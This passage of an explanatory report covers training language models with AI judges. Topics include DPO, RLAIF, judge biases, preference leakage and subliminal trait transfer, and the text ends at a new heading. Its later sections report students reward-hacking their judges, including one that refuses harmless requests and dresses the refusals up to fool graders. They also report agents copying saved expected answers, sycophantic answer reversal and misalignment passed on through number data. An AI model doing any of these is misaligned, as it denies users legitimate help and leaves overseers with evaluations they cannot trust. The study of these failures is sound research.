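$$r(x,y) = \beta \log\frac{q(y \mid x)}{q_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

The last term is impossible to compute in practice, because it sums over every possible answer. But it is the same for both answers to a prompt, and Bradley–Terry uses only the difference between their rewards, so it cancels. What remains is the DPO loss:

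$$L_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\left(\beta \log\frac{q(y_c \mid x)}{q_{\text{ref}}(y_c \mid x)} - \beta \log\frac{q(y_r \mid x)}{q_{\text{ref}}(y_r \mid x)}\right)$$

At the start of training, the student equals the reference, so both log-ratios are zero and the loss is $\log 2$, or 0.69. Suppose that after some training, answer A has a log-ratio of +2 and answer B has a log-ratio of −1. A is then about 7.4 times as likely as it was under the reference, and B about 0.37 times as likely. With $\beta = 0.1$, A leads by 0.1 × (2 + 1) = 0.3. The table shows the next training step if the judge correctly prefers A, and if it prefers B by mistake. The push on an answer is the amount by which the loss changes per unit of that answer's log-probability, with a plus sign if training raises the log-probability.

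| | Judge prefers A | Judge prefers B |
|---|---|---|
| Value inside $\sigma$ | +0.3 | −0.3 |
| Student's implied probability of that verdict | 0.57 | 0.43 |
| Loss | 0.55 | 0.85 |
| Push on A | +0.043 | −0.057 |
| Push on B | −0.043 | +0.057 |

The reversed label pushes harder, and in the opposite direction, because it contradicts what the student has already learned. If a share $p$ of the verdicts on pairs like this one favours A, the average push on A is $\beta(p - 0.57)$. When 80% of the verdicts are right, the average push is still towards A, and it shrinks to zero as the student's implied probability approaches 0.8. Scattered mistakes therefore mostly slow training down. A judge that consistently misjudges one kind of answer does more damage, because most of its verdicts on those answers are wrong.

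### The first AI judges

Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022), in *Constitutional AI*, introduced AI feedback at Anthropic to train an assistant to avoid harmful behaviour without human labels for harm. They first had a helpful model criticise and rewrite its own harmful answers, then fine-tuned a model on the revisions. That model wrote two answers to each of 182,831 prompts meant to provoke bad behaviour, and a language model chose the less harmful one in a multiple-choice question. Each question included one of 16 written principles, picked at random. One principle was to choose the response that "a wise, ethical, polite and friendly person" would be more likely to give. The researchers trained a reward model on these choices and 135,296 human comparisons of helpfulness, then used it for reinforcement learning.

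Crowdworkers judged the resulting assistants less harmful than equally helpful ones trained on human harm labels. But the comparison somewhat favoured AI feedback, because the earlier human raters had often rewarded evasive refusals, whereas the new evaluators had instructions to prefer answers that explained the objection. Too much training also made the assistant preachy, and it added lines such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for" to its answers. When the judge reasoned before its verdict, its probabilities were close to 0 or 1, which led to more extreme responses, so the researchers limited the probabilities to between 40% and 60%.

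Lee and colleagues at Google compared human and AI labels on equal terms, which Constitutional AI had not done. They used a large PaLM 2 model to judge answers for training a much smaller one. On summaries, human evaluators preferred the student trained on AI feedback to the fine-tuned starting model 71% of the time, and the student trained on human feedback 73% of the time. For helpful dialogue, the figures were 63% for AI feedback and 64% for human feedback. When the two students were compared directly, neither had a significant advantage on either task. On prompts that tested harmlessness, 88% of answers from the student trained on AI feedback were harmless, compared with 76% for human feedback and 64% for the starting model.

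The large judge agreed with human preferences on 78% of the summary pairs, while earlier researchers had estimated that human raters agreed with one another on 73% to 77%. The comparison overstates the judge's accuracy, because Lee and colleagues tested it only on pairs where the human rater had been confident. On helpfulness, agreement reached 69% with the best prompt. Agreement on summaries fell to 74% with a medium-sized PaLM 2 and 63% with the smallest. Even so, evaluators preferred the student trained on the smallest judge's verdicts over the starting model 68% of the time, not significantly less than the 71% with the large judge. A fairly noisy judge can evidently be good enough for training a student, as the DPO arithmetic would suggest.

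In 2023, UltraFeedback gave open developers a public data set of AI judgments. Several models answered each prompt, and GPT-4 scored the answers. Later that year, Hugging Face used these rankings to train Zephyr, a 7-billion-parameter chat model, with DPO and no human preference labels. The method needed neither a reward model nor reinforcement learning, which made preference training practical for small teams. The Allen Institute used the same approach on a larger scale for Tülu 3. Strong open-weight models answered 271,000 prompts, GPT-4o scored the answers, and the team paired the highest-scoring answer to each prompt with a lower-scoring one.

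### The gap between two answers

In *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*, Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025) argue that the difference between the two answers in a preference pair matters more than the quality of either. They first showed this with a simple goal, increasing the number of bold section headings in an answer. A small Llama model averaged 5.9 headings. Fine-tuning it on answers with three headings lowered the average to 4.4, as expected from imitation. DPO on pairs where the answer with three headings was preferred to one with two raised the average to 81.1, and the model turned nearly every word into a heading. Reversing the labels lowered the average to 1.1, and training on pairs with three headings in both answers left the original average almost unchanged.

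The model had learned to use more headings, and it used far more than any answer in the data. Preference training can also raise a model's ability above the level shown in its data. Geng and colleagues took the fine-tuned Tülu 3 model with 8 billion parameters, which averaged 57.2 on eleven benchmarks, and replaced its preference data with pairs of answers from two small Qwen models. They always treated the 3-billion-parameter model's answer as better than the 1.5-billion-parameter model's. The student's average rose to 63.4, compared with 63.0 for the original data, which used 70-billion-parameter models to write answers and GPT-4o to judge them. Relabelling the small-model pairs with GPT-4o added little for these pairs. Its labels agreed with the ranking by size 80.5% of the time, and training on them gave an average of 62.9.

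A proof for a simple classifier partly explains why this works. Training moves the student towards the better teacher and away from the worse one. On balance, the difference between the teachers points in the right direction, even if both are weaker than the student. The teachers' errors usually have little to do with the student's, so for a while the student can improve without absorbing much of their error.

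The gap in quality between the two answers does have to be large enough, and the models that write them can be too strong. The student's gains grew until the average gap reached about 0.55 points on GPT-4o's five-point scale, then levelled off. Training on pairs that ranked a 72-billion-parameter model's answers above those of a 32- or 14-billion-parameter model made the student worse. DPO's loss depends on how likely one answer is relative to the other, so it can fall while both become less likely. Geng and colleagues suspect that the student was learning to avoid good answers because they were paired with slightly better ones.

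Ettinger and colleagues ran into the same problem when they tried to improve the judge for the Olmo 3 chat model. They replaced GPT-4o with GPT-4.1 and updated the pool of models writing the answers, but the new data worked no better than the data they had used for OLMo 2. They concluded that the models in the pool had all become too good, which left too little contrast between their answers. The table gives the average on nine benchmarks for a 7-billion-parameter student.

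| Preference data | Average |
|---|---|
| None | 51.9 |
| OLMo 2's data | 55.5 |
| Newer writers, GPT-4.1 as judge | 55.4 |
| The same, with weak models always among the writers | 56.3 |
| The same, with the worst answer always the rejected one | 57.4 |
| Large Qwen model over tiny Qwen model, no judge | 57.6 |
| Judged pairs and Qwen pairs together | 60.4 |

Making the rejected answers worse helped, although neither a better judge nor better writers had helped before. The final mixture did better than either of its halves alone, but more than two thirds of its lead over the Qwen pairs came from a single reasoning benchmark.

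The released data has about 260,000 pairs: 125,000 from the two Qwen models, 125,000 in which GPT-4.1 judged answers from 23 open models, and 10,000 built from longer conversations. Both methods tended to favour long answers, so in the chat and conversation data the team kept only pairs whose answers differed in length by at most 100 tokens. The filter lowered scores somewhat on mathematics benchmarks, but the student model, which now gave shorter answers, did better after the later reinforcement learning. Scores on one chat test and one logic test stopped improving at around 75,000 to 100,000 pairs.

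Curci, Simonazzi and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis*, dispute that a fixed pair of models can replace a judge. They regenerated OLMo 2's preference data with several such pairs. Judged data from many models raised a 1-billion-parameter student's average score by 4.80 points, while the single-pair versions lowered it by 0.14 on average. They argue that the student learns to recognise the larger model's habits. If that model uses bullet points in 80% of its answers and the smaller one in 30%, "prefer bullet points" predicts the label 75% of the time, and collecting more pairs doesn't remove the shortcut. When many models write the answers, their habits partly cancel out. In one test on school mathematics, a simple classifier that used only formatting ranked a randomly picked preferred answer above a randomly picked rejected one 83% of the time for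 two OLMo 2 models, and every time for another pair.

The two sets of results are hard to reconcile. Student size alone does not explain the disagreement, because Geng and colleagues matched OLMo 2's judged data on a 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2 student, while Curci and colleagues saw disappointing results on students of up to 8 billion parameters. The choice of models that write the answers may explain it. When Curci and colleagues drew answers from nine models, still without a judge, three of four students improved over single-pair data, though none did as well as with judged data. A developer who can afford a judge has good reason to use one, provided the pairs also contain some clearly worse answers.

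### Rubrics as live rewards

DPO suits a fixed collection of pairs. For reinforcement learning on tasks that no program can check, developers have increasingly turned to rubrics. In *Rubrics as Rewards*, Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained models on medical and scientific questions, each with its own list of criteria, and had a judge assess every attempt. Compared with using a judge that gave a single score, their best version achieved relative improvements of up to 31% on HealthBench, a test of medical conversations, and 7% on GPQA-Diamond, a test of graduate-level science. HealthBench also grades answers with rubrics, so the larger gain may partly reflect training on that form of assessment. Rubrics also helped small judges agree better with the intended preferences, perhaps because answering a yes-or-no question about one fact is easier than giving an overall mark.

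Developers can also inspect a rubric. Unlike a score of 6, a failed criterion indicates what went wrong, and *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) lists this as a main benefit of the method. Rubrics are also useful in mathematics, where a program can check only the final answer. According to the survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), researchers have used them to penalise unsound steps that happen to end in the right result. Others have combined checkable rewards for questions with definite answers and rubric rewards for open-ended ones, and found that this worked better than either alone.

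Olmo 3 is a simpler example of why such mixtures help. When Ettinger and colleagues trained the student only on instructions that a program could check, such as limits on format, it followed them better but its chat scores fell. Adding other tasks, including chat prompts with a live judge, kept the chat scores up and preserved the gains in following instructions. *Judging the Judges* (2026) uses several judges during training and makes their disagreement part of the reward.

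### Learning standards without copying words

Each verdict the small laboratory bought carries at most one bit of information, so all fifty thousand fit into about six kilobytes, roughly the length of a two-page letter. Fifty thousand answers from the teacher, at 200 words each, would come to ten million words. The student can learn from the verdicts only which of its own ways of answering to use more often. Even if the judge could produce a better solution than either attempt, the verdict would not contain that solution.

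But preference labels alone can greatly change a student's behavior. In *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026) measured how often an Olmo 3 student abandoned a correct answer when the user objected. The rate was 12% before preference training. DPO on the Qwen pairs raised it to 35% when the large model's answers were preferred and lowered it to 0.6% when the labels were reversed. Both runs used the same text, and the team found no example in it of a model abandoning a correct answer after an objection. Those labels came from model size, but a judge's verdicts enter the loss in the same way.

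Many data sets mix ranking with copying. GPT-4.1 wrote none of the answers it judged for Olmo 3, but DPO still trained the student to favour other models' sentences. A full record of a preference pair's origin has to name the writer of each answer as well as the judge. Interconnects counts both writing and judging as distillation, and Lee and colleagues also count training a reward model on AI labels. Whether a seller's terms restrict the use of a judge's output as short as "1" is a separate, legal question.

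### What developers give up

*Understanding Reinforcement Learning for Model Training, and future directions with GRAPE* (2025) describes human feedback as "high-noise, low-bias" and AI feedback as the opposite. Human raters get tired, misread answers and disagree. Many of their mistakes cancel in a large data set, and some of their disagreement reflects real differences in what people want. A single AI judge applies one set of preferences, so its errors repeat. For example, it may favour long answers or, as Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) found in *Preference Leakage*, students trained on a related model's output.

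Cost is the most obvious reason to accept this. Geng and colleagues estimate that using GPT-4o on the Tülu 3 data cost about $10,000, or less than four cents a prompt. Lambert estimates that a human comparison costs one to ten dollars, so one comparison per prompt would have cost between $271,000 and $2.7 million. In 2023, Lee and colleagues estimated a smaller saving, but still more than tenfold.

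An AI judge also makes it faster to correct standards that a developer decides were wrong. Bai and colleagues suspected that their older human labels had taught models to be evasive. To correct that with human labellers, they would have had to write new instructions and collect the comparisons again. With an AI judge, they could rewrite a principle and rerun the labelling, as they did when their assistants became too accusatory. The judge also applies the new principle to every pair, which is hard to achieve with a changing group of contractors.

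Developers can usually combine human and AI labels. Bai and colleagues kept human labels for helpfulness, and *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* notes that many systems still use some human supervision as an anchor. But adding human labels to AI ones may not help. Lee and colleagues tried the combination and did no better than with human feedback alone. For high-stakes uses in medicine, law and employment, they recommend treating carefully trained human experts as the gold standard.

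## Errors a judge passes on, and judges related to the student

The small laboratory trained its student on fifty thousand verdicts from one commercial model, and some of them were wrong. The laboratory needs to know how many, and also whether the mistakes have something in common, because a student can learn a repeated mistake as if it were a standard.

### Agreement with people

The simplest measure of a judge is the share of pairs on which it picks the same answer as a person. Two people tossing coins would agree on half the pairs, so researchers often correct for chance. Krippendorff's alpha does this by comparing the disagreement they observe, $D_o$, with the disagreement that chance would produce, $D_e$:

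$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{D_o}{D_e}$$

If a judge and a person agree on 80% of pairs where chance would give 50%, alpha is 1 − 0.2/0.5, or 0.6.

The best-known result comes from the 2023 study that introduced MT-Bench, a set of test conversations. Strong judges agreed with human preferences on more than 80% of general chat tasks, according to *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (2026). *Adapting LLM Judges to Observed Human Annotation Policy through Soft Prompt Tuning* (2026) describes this as comparable to the agreement among the human raters.

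Such comparisons can make a judge look better than it is. Researchers usually combine several people's ratings of an answer into a median and test the judge against that. A median is steadier than one person's rating, so a judge can match it more closely than two people match each other, even if the judge is no better than they are. He, Shan and colleagues (2026), in *When Agreement Hides Disagreement*, made the comparison fairer by also testing each person against the median of the others. On three software-engineering benchmarks, the best judge from each original study fell below this human baseline overall, and Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5 brought no consistent improvement. Judges pass this kind of test on some tasks. In *STATe-of-Thoughts* (2026), people compared the quality of arguments, and two people agreed only 56% of the time. In 84% of cases, the judge matched the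 group at least as well as a person left out of it did.

When one answer is objectively right, researchers can test a judge without asking people for their preferences. In *JEV-as-a-Judge*, Li, Miao and colleagues (2026) ran many judges on RewardBench and on 350 pairs from JudgeBench. RewardBench is a broad set of comparisons covering chat, safety and reasoning. JudgeBench tests whether a judge can pick the correct answer to hard questions in knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and code. Guessing would score 50% on either.

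| Judge | RewardBench | JudgeBench | Price of 1,000 verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | 89.1 | 64.0 | $0.39 |
| GPT-4.1 | 90.9 | 71.7 | $1.95 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.1 | 76.0 | $0.51 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 91.1 | 88.9 | $5.89 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 92.9 | 93.1 | $6.09 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 92.5 | 93.1 | $12.18 |

These judges score about the same on RewardBench, but newer ones score much higher on JudgeBench than GPT-4.1, which ranked answers for Olmo 3's chat data. The laboratory could get all its verdicts from GPT-6 Astra for about $610.

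A judge's skill on questions with a right answer doesn't carry over to matters of taste. In *DSArena* (2026), three recent judges, including Claude Sonnet 5.5, agreed with people on only 66% to 67% of 500 comparisons of data-science agents' work. The judges gave more weight than people did to statistical justification and less to clear visual presentation. Judges with high average accuracy can also do poorly on hard cases. In *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (2026), judges were right on 96% to 97% of items overall but on only about 60% to 70% of the ambiguous ones.

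### Order, length and style

The order of the answers can strongly affect a judge's verdict. In *Who Judges Matters*, Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026) had judges from four older open-weight families compare pairs of answers in both orders, and 55.4% of the verdicts reversed. Random indecision alone cannot explain a rate that high, because a judge that picks its favoured answer with probability $p$ each time, independently, reverses itself with probability $2p(1-p)$, which is never more than 50%. The Gemma 2 judge reversed on 78.8% of pairs, about the rate expected if it ignored the content and chose the first answer 88% of the time.

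Showing the judge both orders and treating conflicting verdicts as ties cancels the effect of position, but also discards any real preference the judge had on those pairs. With the Gemma judge, nearly four fifths of the data would become ties. This remedy matters less for newer judges. GPT-6 reversed its verdict on 1.5% of RewardBench pairs and 0.9% of JudgeBench pairs. JEV, a cheap commercial judge that returns only a verdict and its probability, gained just 0.6 points of accuracy from averaging the two orders on 1,610 pairs, a gain that could be due to chance.

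Length bias varies between judges. *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (2026) reports it in three judges but not in a fourth, a Skywork reward model. JEV showed no sign of it on JudgeBench. When the answers differed in length, it chose the longer one 46% of the time, and the longer one was right 50% of the time.

When a judge does favor longer answers, its accuracy can hide how much harm the bias does. Suppose a judge compares 10,000 pairs, and the better answer is also the longer one in 6,000 of them. The judge gets 2,000 pairs wrong, always by choosing a longer answer that is worse, so the longer answer wins 8,000 times. A second judge also gets 2,000 pairs wrong, but at random. About 1,200 of its mistakes fall on pairs where the longer answer was better and 800 on the rest, so the longer answer wins about 6,000 − 1,200 + 800 = 5,600 times.

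| | Random errors | Errors that favour length |
|---|---|---|
| Verdicts for the better answer | 80% | 80% |
| Verdicts for the longer answer | 56% | 80% |

A student that learns what makes an answer better can account for 80% of the second judge's verdicts, while one that learns only to write more can account for 56%. Either student can account for 80% of the first judge's verdicts, so training on those verdicts doesn't favor learning what makes an answer better, and writing more is easier to learn.

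A human audit would catch this only if the auditors checked whether each error favoured the longer answer. People who rechecked 200 random pairs would find about 40 mistakes whether the judge was biased or made random errors. All 40 would favour the longer answer if the judge was biased, compared with about 16 if its errors were random. The sample also has to resemble the material the judge will work on. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) describes developers who tuned a judge until it matched human labels 80% of the time on a small subset of their test suite. On the full suite, the same prompt matched the human labels 51.9% of the time.

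Developers can also correct for length directly, as the Olmo 3 team did when it kept only chat pairs of similar length. This removes length as a shortcut but does not make the judge more accurate. On JudgeBench pairs whose answers differed in length by no more than about 15%, JEV scored 75.1%, compared with 94.1% for GPT-6.

Confident, polished writing is harder to control for than length. RM-Bench holds the content of two answers fixed and varies how elaborately each is written. Li, Miao and colleagues found that JEV chose the right answer 85.4% of the time when the styles matched and 76.6% when the wrong answer was more elaborate. GPT-6's accuracy fell only from 91.8% to 90.1%, so a stronger judge largely solved this problem. When the researchers sent GPT-6 only the pairs on which JEV was less confident, the combination scored 93.4% on 1,610 pairs from RewardBench and JudgeBench. GPT-6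 alone scored 92.5%, and the combination cost 41% as much. Combining the judges worked less well when the wrong answer was more elaborate, because JEV was more often confident and wrong on those pairs.

### A judge's own text

Judges often rate their own answers above other models'. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) gives raw scores for ten judges. GPT-5.5 rated its own text 0.86 points higher than other models' text, while Grok 4.3 rated its own 0.67 points lower. Such gaps may reflect only differences in answer quality, and the apparent self-preference disappeared once the researchers controlled for quality.

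A judge that votes for its own wrong answer may not be favouring itself, because a model that cannot solve a problem is likely to be a poor judge of other attempts at it. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues, 2026) therefore compared how a judge voted on its own inferior answer with how it voted on another model's inferior answer to the same question. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test, Qwen 2.5 72B gave its own inferior answers a 62% chance of winning, 19 percentage points more than it gave other models' inferior answers. Across 37,448 comparisons, 10.4% of the measured self-preference remained after this control. Asking the judge to reason before voting helped in some cases but made the Qwen judges more partial to their own text.

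How much self-preference a judge shows also depends on how it is measured. In a medical test, *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) reports some self-preference in every judge and the most in two GPT models. One of these, Terra, had the most negative self-preference of any judge in raw points, yet ranked its own answers above 93.7% of competitors. Both results are possible because a strict judge can give its own answers low scores and still score competitors lower.

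A judge may also favour answers from its own model family. Awuni and colleagues tested whether each family received more support from its own judge than from the other three judges. This comparison keeps a judge from looking biased merely because its family wins often. All four families received more support from their own judge, by 3.4 to 8.4 percentage points. Familiarity may be part of the reason, since a judge gave the tokens in its own family's answers about twice the probability it gave those in other families' answers. Adjusting for this reduced the estimated effect by 61%, but the adjustment can't establish the cause.

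A panel of unrelated judges should dilute these preferences. If three judges are each right 80% of the time and their errors are independent, the majority is right 89.6% of the time, but if they all make the same errors, it stays at 80%. Real panels tend to be closer to the second case. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), the median verdict of three judges never beat the best single judge, and it repeated 73 of the 84 errors that a cheaper model had made with high confidence. In *LLMAdBench* (2026), one small judge trained on human preferences matched people more often than a majority vote of eight untrained judges. *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth*, however, cites a study in which a panel of small judges from different families matched people better than one large judge. A mixed panel is most useful for stopping one model family's preferences from deciding the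 result. Awuni and colleagues found that changing which families judged could change the outcome, and that a panel with one judge from a candidate's family differed from the balanced panel on 18.5% of comparisons.

### Preference leakage

A judge can favour a student from a different model family if the student trained on text from the judge or a related model. In *Preference Leakage*, Li and colleagues (a different team from the one that tested JEV) distinguish three ways a teacher and judge can be related. They can be the same model, one can inherit from the other through further fine-tuning or training on its outputs, or they can belong to the same family, like two versions of GPT.

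The team used GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B as both teachers and judges. Each teacher answered the same 30,000 prompts, and the team fine-tuned separate copies of the base models Mistral 7B and Qwen 2.5 14B on each teacher's answers. The judges then compared the students' answers on Arena-Hard, which has 500 difficult questions, and AlpacaEval 2.0, which has 805 questions and adjusts for answer length.

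Let $W_{ij}$ be the win rate that judge $j$ gives the student of teacher $i$ when two students compete. The preference leakage score for teachers $i$ and $j$ is

$$\text{PLS}(i,j) = \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{W_{ii}-A_{ij}}{A_{ij}} + \frac{W_{jj}-A_{ji}}{A_{ji}}\right), \qquad A_{ij} = \frac{W_{ii}+W_{ij}}{2}$$

$A_{ij}$ is the average win rate that the two judges give the student of teacher $i$. The score is zero if the judges agree and positive if each gives its own student a higher win rate than the other judge does. On AlpacaEval 2.0, GPT-4o gave its own Mistral student a win rate of 55.1%, while Gemini gave that student 36.8%. The average is 45.95%, so GPT-4o's figure is 19.9% above it. Gemini gave its own student 63.2%, which is 16.9% above that student's average of 54.05%. The score is the mean of the two percentages, 18.4%. For evenly matched students, it roughly equals the gap in percentage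 points between the two judges' win rates for the same student.

| Student | Teachers and judges | Arena-Hard | AlpacaEval 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | GPT-4o and Gemini | 28.7% | 18.4% |
| Mistral 7B | GPT-4o and Llama | −1.5% | 1.4% |
| Mistral 7B | Llama and Gemini | 13.1% | 19.8% |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | GPT-4o and Gemini | 37.1% | 18.6% |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | GPT-4o and Llama | 1.0% | 2.3% |
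| Qwen 2.5 14B | Llama and Gemini | 25.4% | 18.4% |

The large scores all involve Gemini, which also showed the strongest bias when people checked 100 of the questions. Leakage can therefore be severe, but its size depends heavily on the models. The scores on AlpacaEval 2.0 show that correcting for length doesn't remove the leakage.

Li and colleagues tested the other relationships using Mistral students and the GPT-4o and Gemini pairing. To test inheritance, they had a student already trained on the judge's answers write the data for a new student.

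| Relationship between teacher and judge | Average score |
|---|---|
| Same model | 23.6% |
| Inheritance, same prompts | 19.3% |
| Inheritance, new prompts | 22.3% |
| Same family, same series | 8.9% |
| Same family, different series | 2.8% |

Adding another student to the chain hardly weakened the effect. The training method mattered more, and the score fell from 23.6% to 5.2% when the teachers supplied only rankings for DPO. Mixing in other data reduced leakage proportionally, with no clear threshold below which it disappeared. The smallest students had the highest scores, perhaps because they learn mostly repeated surface features. Leakage was weaker on mathematics than on writing or programming.

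Leakage is hard to detect, partly because developers seldom disclose what their models trained on. Judges asked to recognise their own students' answers also scored around the level of guessing. Yet a small classifier identified which of the three teachers a student had learned from with 82.4% accuracy, so the answers carry traces of the teacher. Some of these traces are stylistic, since rewriting answers to remove their style lowered the leakage score for the GPT and Gemini pairing from 17.5% to 9.0%.

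A laboratory might train one student on GPT-4o's answers and another on Gemini's, then use one of those two models to judge which student to release. With the Mistral students above, each model would choose the student trained on its own answers. Judging with a different model from the same company would reduce the bias but might not remove it. A third company's model would be safer, unless it had also learned from one of the teachers' outputs. *A Statistical Framework for Auditing Behavioral Dependence and Induced Bias* (2026) makes the general point that agreement between related models is not independent verification.

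If the laboratory has to use a related judge, it will probably need some human labels. Li and colleagues tested remedies on pairs that people had already judged, measuring how far GPT-4's errors favoured its own side. The bias was 17.8 points at first and 18.3 after they told the judge to be impartial. Paraphrasing raised it to 18.7, despite the earlier success with removing style, and having the judge reason before its verdict lowered it to 15.6. The best method estimated the judge's bias on similar labelled examples and subtracted it, lowering the bias to 7.3.

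### Students that exploit the judge

If a judge sometimes overrates a certain kind of bad answer, a student trained with reinforcement learning can learn to produce such answers routinely. Researchers call this reward hacking.

Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, used a large model, GPT-OSS-120B, as the standard of quality. They trained smaller judges to reproduce its scores, used those judges to train students, and then had GPT-OSS-120B score the results. When the judges scored answers without reasoning first, the students eventually got almost perfect scores from their own judge while their scores from GPT-OSS-120B fell. Larger judges delayed this but didn't prevent it.

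A Llama student with 8 billion parameters, trained with a judge that reasoned before scoring, learned to refuse harmless requests and surround each refusal with text that made it look correct. Such judges had seemed to fix the problem, because their students earned high marks from the large model too. The trick also worked on a different judge, GPT-4.1, in the creative-writing part of Arena-Hard, where the student scored 89.6%, ahead of Gemini 2.5 at 85.2%. Rewriting the large model's instructions to warn against the trick failed repeatedly, but a person could see it by reading the answers, which is how the researchers found it.

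On an ordinary test, a 14-billion-parameter judge with rubrics reached an agreement of 89.7 with the large model, but it still produced students whose real marks collapsed. An 8-billion-parameter reasoning judge had almost the same agreement, 89.3, but its students learned to fool the large model as well. A developer therefore cannot use agreement on a fixed set of answers to predict how reliable a judge will remain once a student starts optimising against it.

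A developer may be able to predict which of the judge's flaws a student will exploit first. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, multiplied how often a student already produced each type of fake answer by how often the judge accepted it. In all 12 main runs where exploitation occurred, the student first exploited the type with the highest product. The judge's acceptance rate alone predicted the right type in only 6. Exploitation occurred only on hard problems, where a fake may be the only answer in its group to earn a reward, so training reinforces it strongly. The student was small, and the researchers had planted the fakes in its fine-tuning data. Without planting, no exploitation appeared within 300 training steps.

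For tasks with definite answers, a program is a safer source of reward. Lyu and colleagues compared their answer checker with a blind human audit of 200 responses. The two agreed on 195. The checker rejected the other five, which were correct but in the wrong format, so it passed no wrong answers in this sample. Developers still have to keep the solutions out of the model's reach. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* describes early tests in which agents with access to the file system found saved results and copied the expected answers. The small laboratory could use a program to check arithmetic or code, but people would still need to read a sample of its assistant's explanations of why the sky is blue.

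## Traits and safeguards that pass from teacher to student

The small laboratory's assistant may have picked up traits from its teacher that nobody meant to teach it, even if people there read a sample of its answers and find nothing wrong. Some inherited traits are easy to see in the training text, such as the lists and confident tone that early student models copied from ChatGPT. Others can pass through text that seems unrelated to them.

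### Owls in number sequences

Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) named this effect subliminal learning. They told a teacher model that it loved owls and had it continue sequences of numbers. They removed any output that referred to the trait and used the rest to fine-tune a student, which was a copy of the same model without the owl instruction. *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (Gisler, He and Qiu, 2026) reports that the student then chose owls as its favourite animal 48 percentage points more often than the baseline.

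Cloud and colleagues repeated the experiment with a teacher that gave malicious answers after they fine-tuned it to be misaligned. Students trained on its numbers gave more unethical and dangerous answers, even though the team had removed numbers with bad associations, such as 666 and 911. In Scientific American's *Student AIs pick up unexpected traits from teachers through subliminal learning*, the policy researcher Merve Hickok suspected that meaningful references had slipped through the filters. Cloud replied that even the model that wrote the numbers did no better than chance at telling which ones were linked to a trait.

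Gisler and colleagues tested a stricter version in ordinary English. They told GPT-4.1 nano to love a particular animal and had it paraphrase 1,000 sentences on unrelated subjects. A second model scored each paraphrase, and the team discarded any that strayed from the original meaning. A copy of GPT-4.1 nano trained on paraphrases from the teacher told to love dolphins chose dolphins 19.1 points more often than a copy trained on paraphrases from a neutral teacher. The increase was 11.1 points for eagles and under 4 for three other animals, including owls, where it could have been chance. When the dolphin teacher paraphrased insults to dolphins instead, the student's preference for dolphins still rose by 18.1 points.

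### Why the starting model matters

Subliminal learning is most reliable when the teacher and student start from the same parameters, and a short calculation shows why. Let $\theta_0$ be the shared starting parameters and $L$ a loss that falls as a model comes to like owls. The teacher takes one small training step of size $\eta_T$, which changes its parameters by

$$\Delta = -\eta_T \nabla L(\theta_0)$$

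where $\nabla L$ is the direction in which the loss rises fastest. The step also slightly changes the teacher's other outputs, including the numbers it writes. That change is approximately $J\Delta$, where the matrix $J$ holds the rate at which each number output responds to each parameter.

The student also starts at $\theta_0$. It takes a step of size $\eta$ to reduce the squared difference between its number outputs and the teacher's, which changes its parameters by $\delta = \eta J^\top J\Delta$. The resulting change in its owl loss is approximately

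$$\nabla L(\theta_0)^\top \delta = -\frac{\eta}{\eta_T}\,\lVert J\Delta\rVert^2 \le 0$$

A squared length cannot be negative, so the student's owl loss falls or stays the same, although the student trained only on numbers.

A model with two parameters, $a$ and $b$, illustrates this. Both parameters start at zero, the model's liking for owls is $2a+b$, and its number output is $a+3b$. Training the teacher to like owls moves it to $a=0.2$, $b=0.1$, where its liking for owls and its number output are both 0.5. The most direct way for the student to output 0.5 is to move to $a=0.05$, $b=0.15$, which raises its liking for owls to 0.25. A different student, whose number output is $a-3b$, can match the teacher's output by moving to $a=0.05$, $b=-0.15$, but its liking for owls falls to −0.05.

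Real training takes many steps, so the guarantee no longer strictly holds. Li, Ying and colleagues (2026) argue in *Why Ghost Outputs Teach* that part of the effect survives those steps. They study a small image classifier, which is much easier to analyse than a language model.

*Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (Blank, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) traced most of the effect in two open language models to a single steering vector, a fixed set of values added to a model's internal activations. An instruction to love cats shifts the teacher's activations along this vector, and training on the numbers the teacher writes shifts the student's activations in nearly the same direction. When the team removed the vector from the teacher while it wrote the numbers, the student acquired almost none of the trait. Different models represent the same idea with different vectors, which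 would explain why the trait seldom passes between them.

Long and Paulo (2026), in *Instilling Behavior by Not Training on Specific Random Numbers*, produced a similar effect without a teacher. They trained models on random numbers but left out those they predicted would push a model away from a chosen animal, and this changed the model's reported favourite. The numbers that worked best varied between models, and even between training runs with the same recipe, so the numbers have no hidden meaning that every model shares.

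Blank and colleagues found the effect only with low-rank training, which saves compute by adjusting a small set of added parameters, and not when they fine-tuned the whole model. *Subliminal Steering* (2026) reports that instructing the teacher to have a preference produced meaningful transfer in only one of four models. The same method failed to transfer more complex ideas, such as "AI is superior to humans".

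### Misaligned teachers

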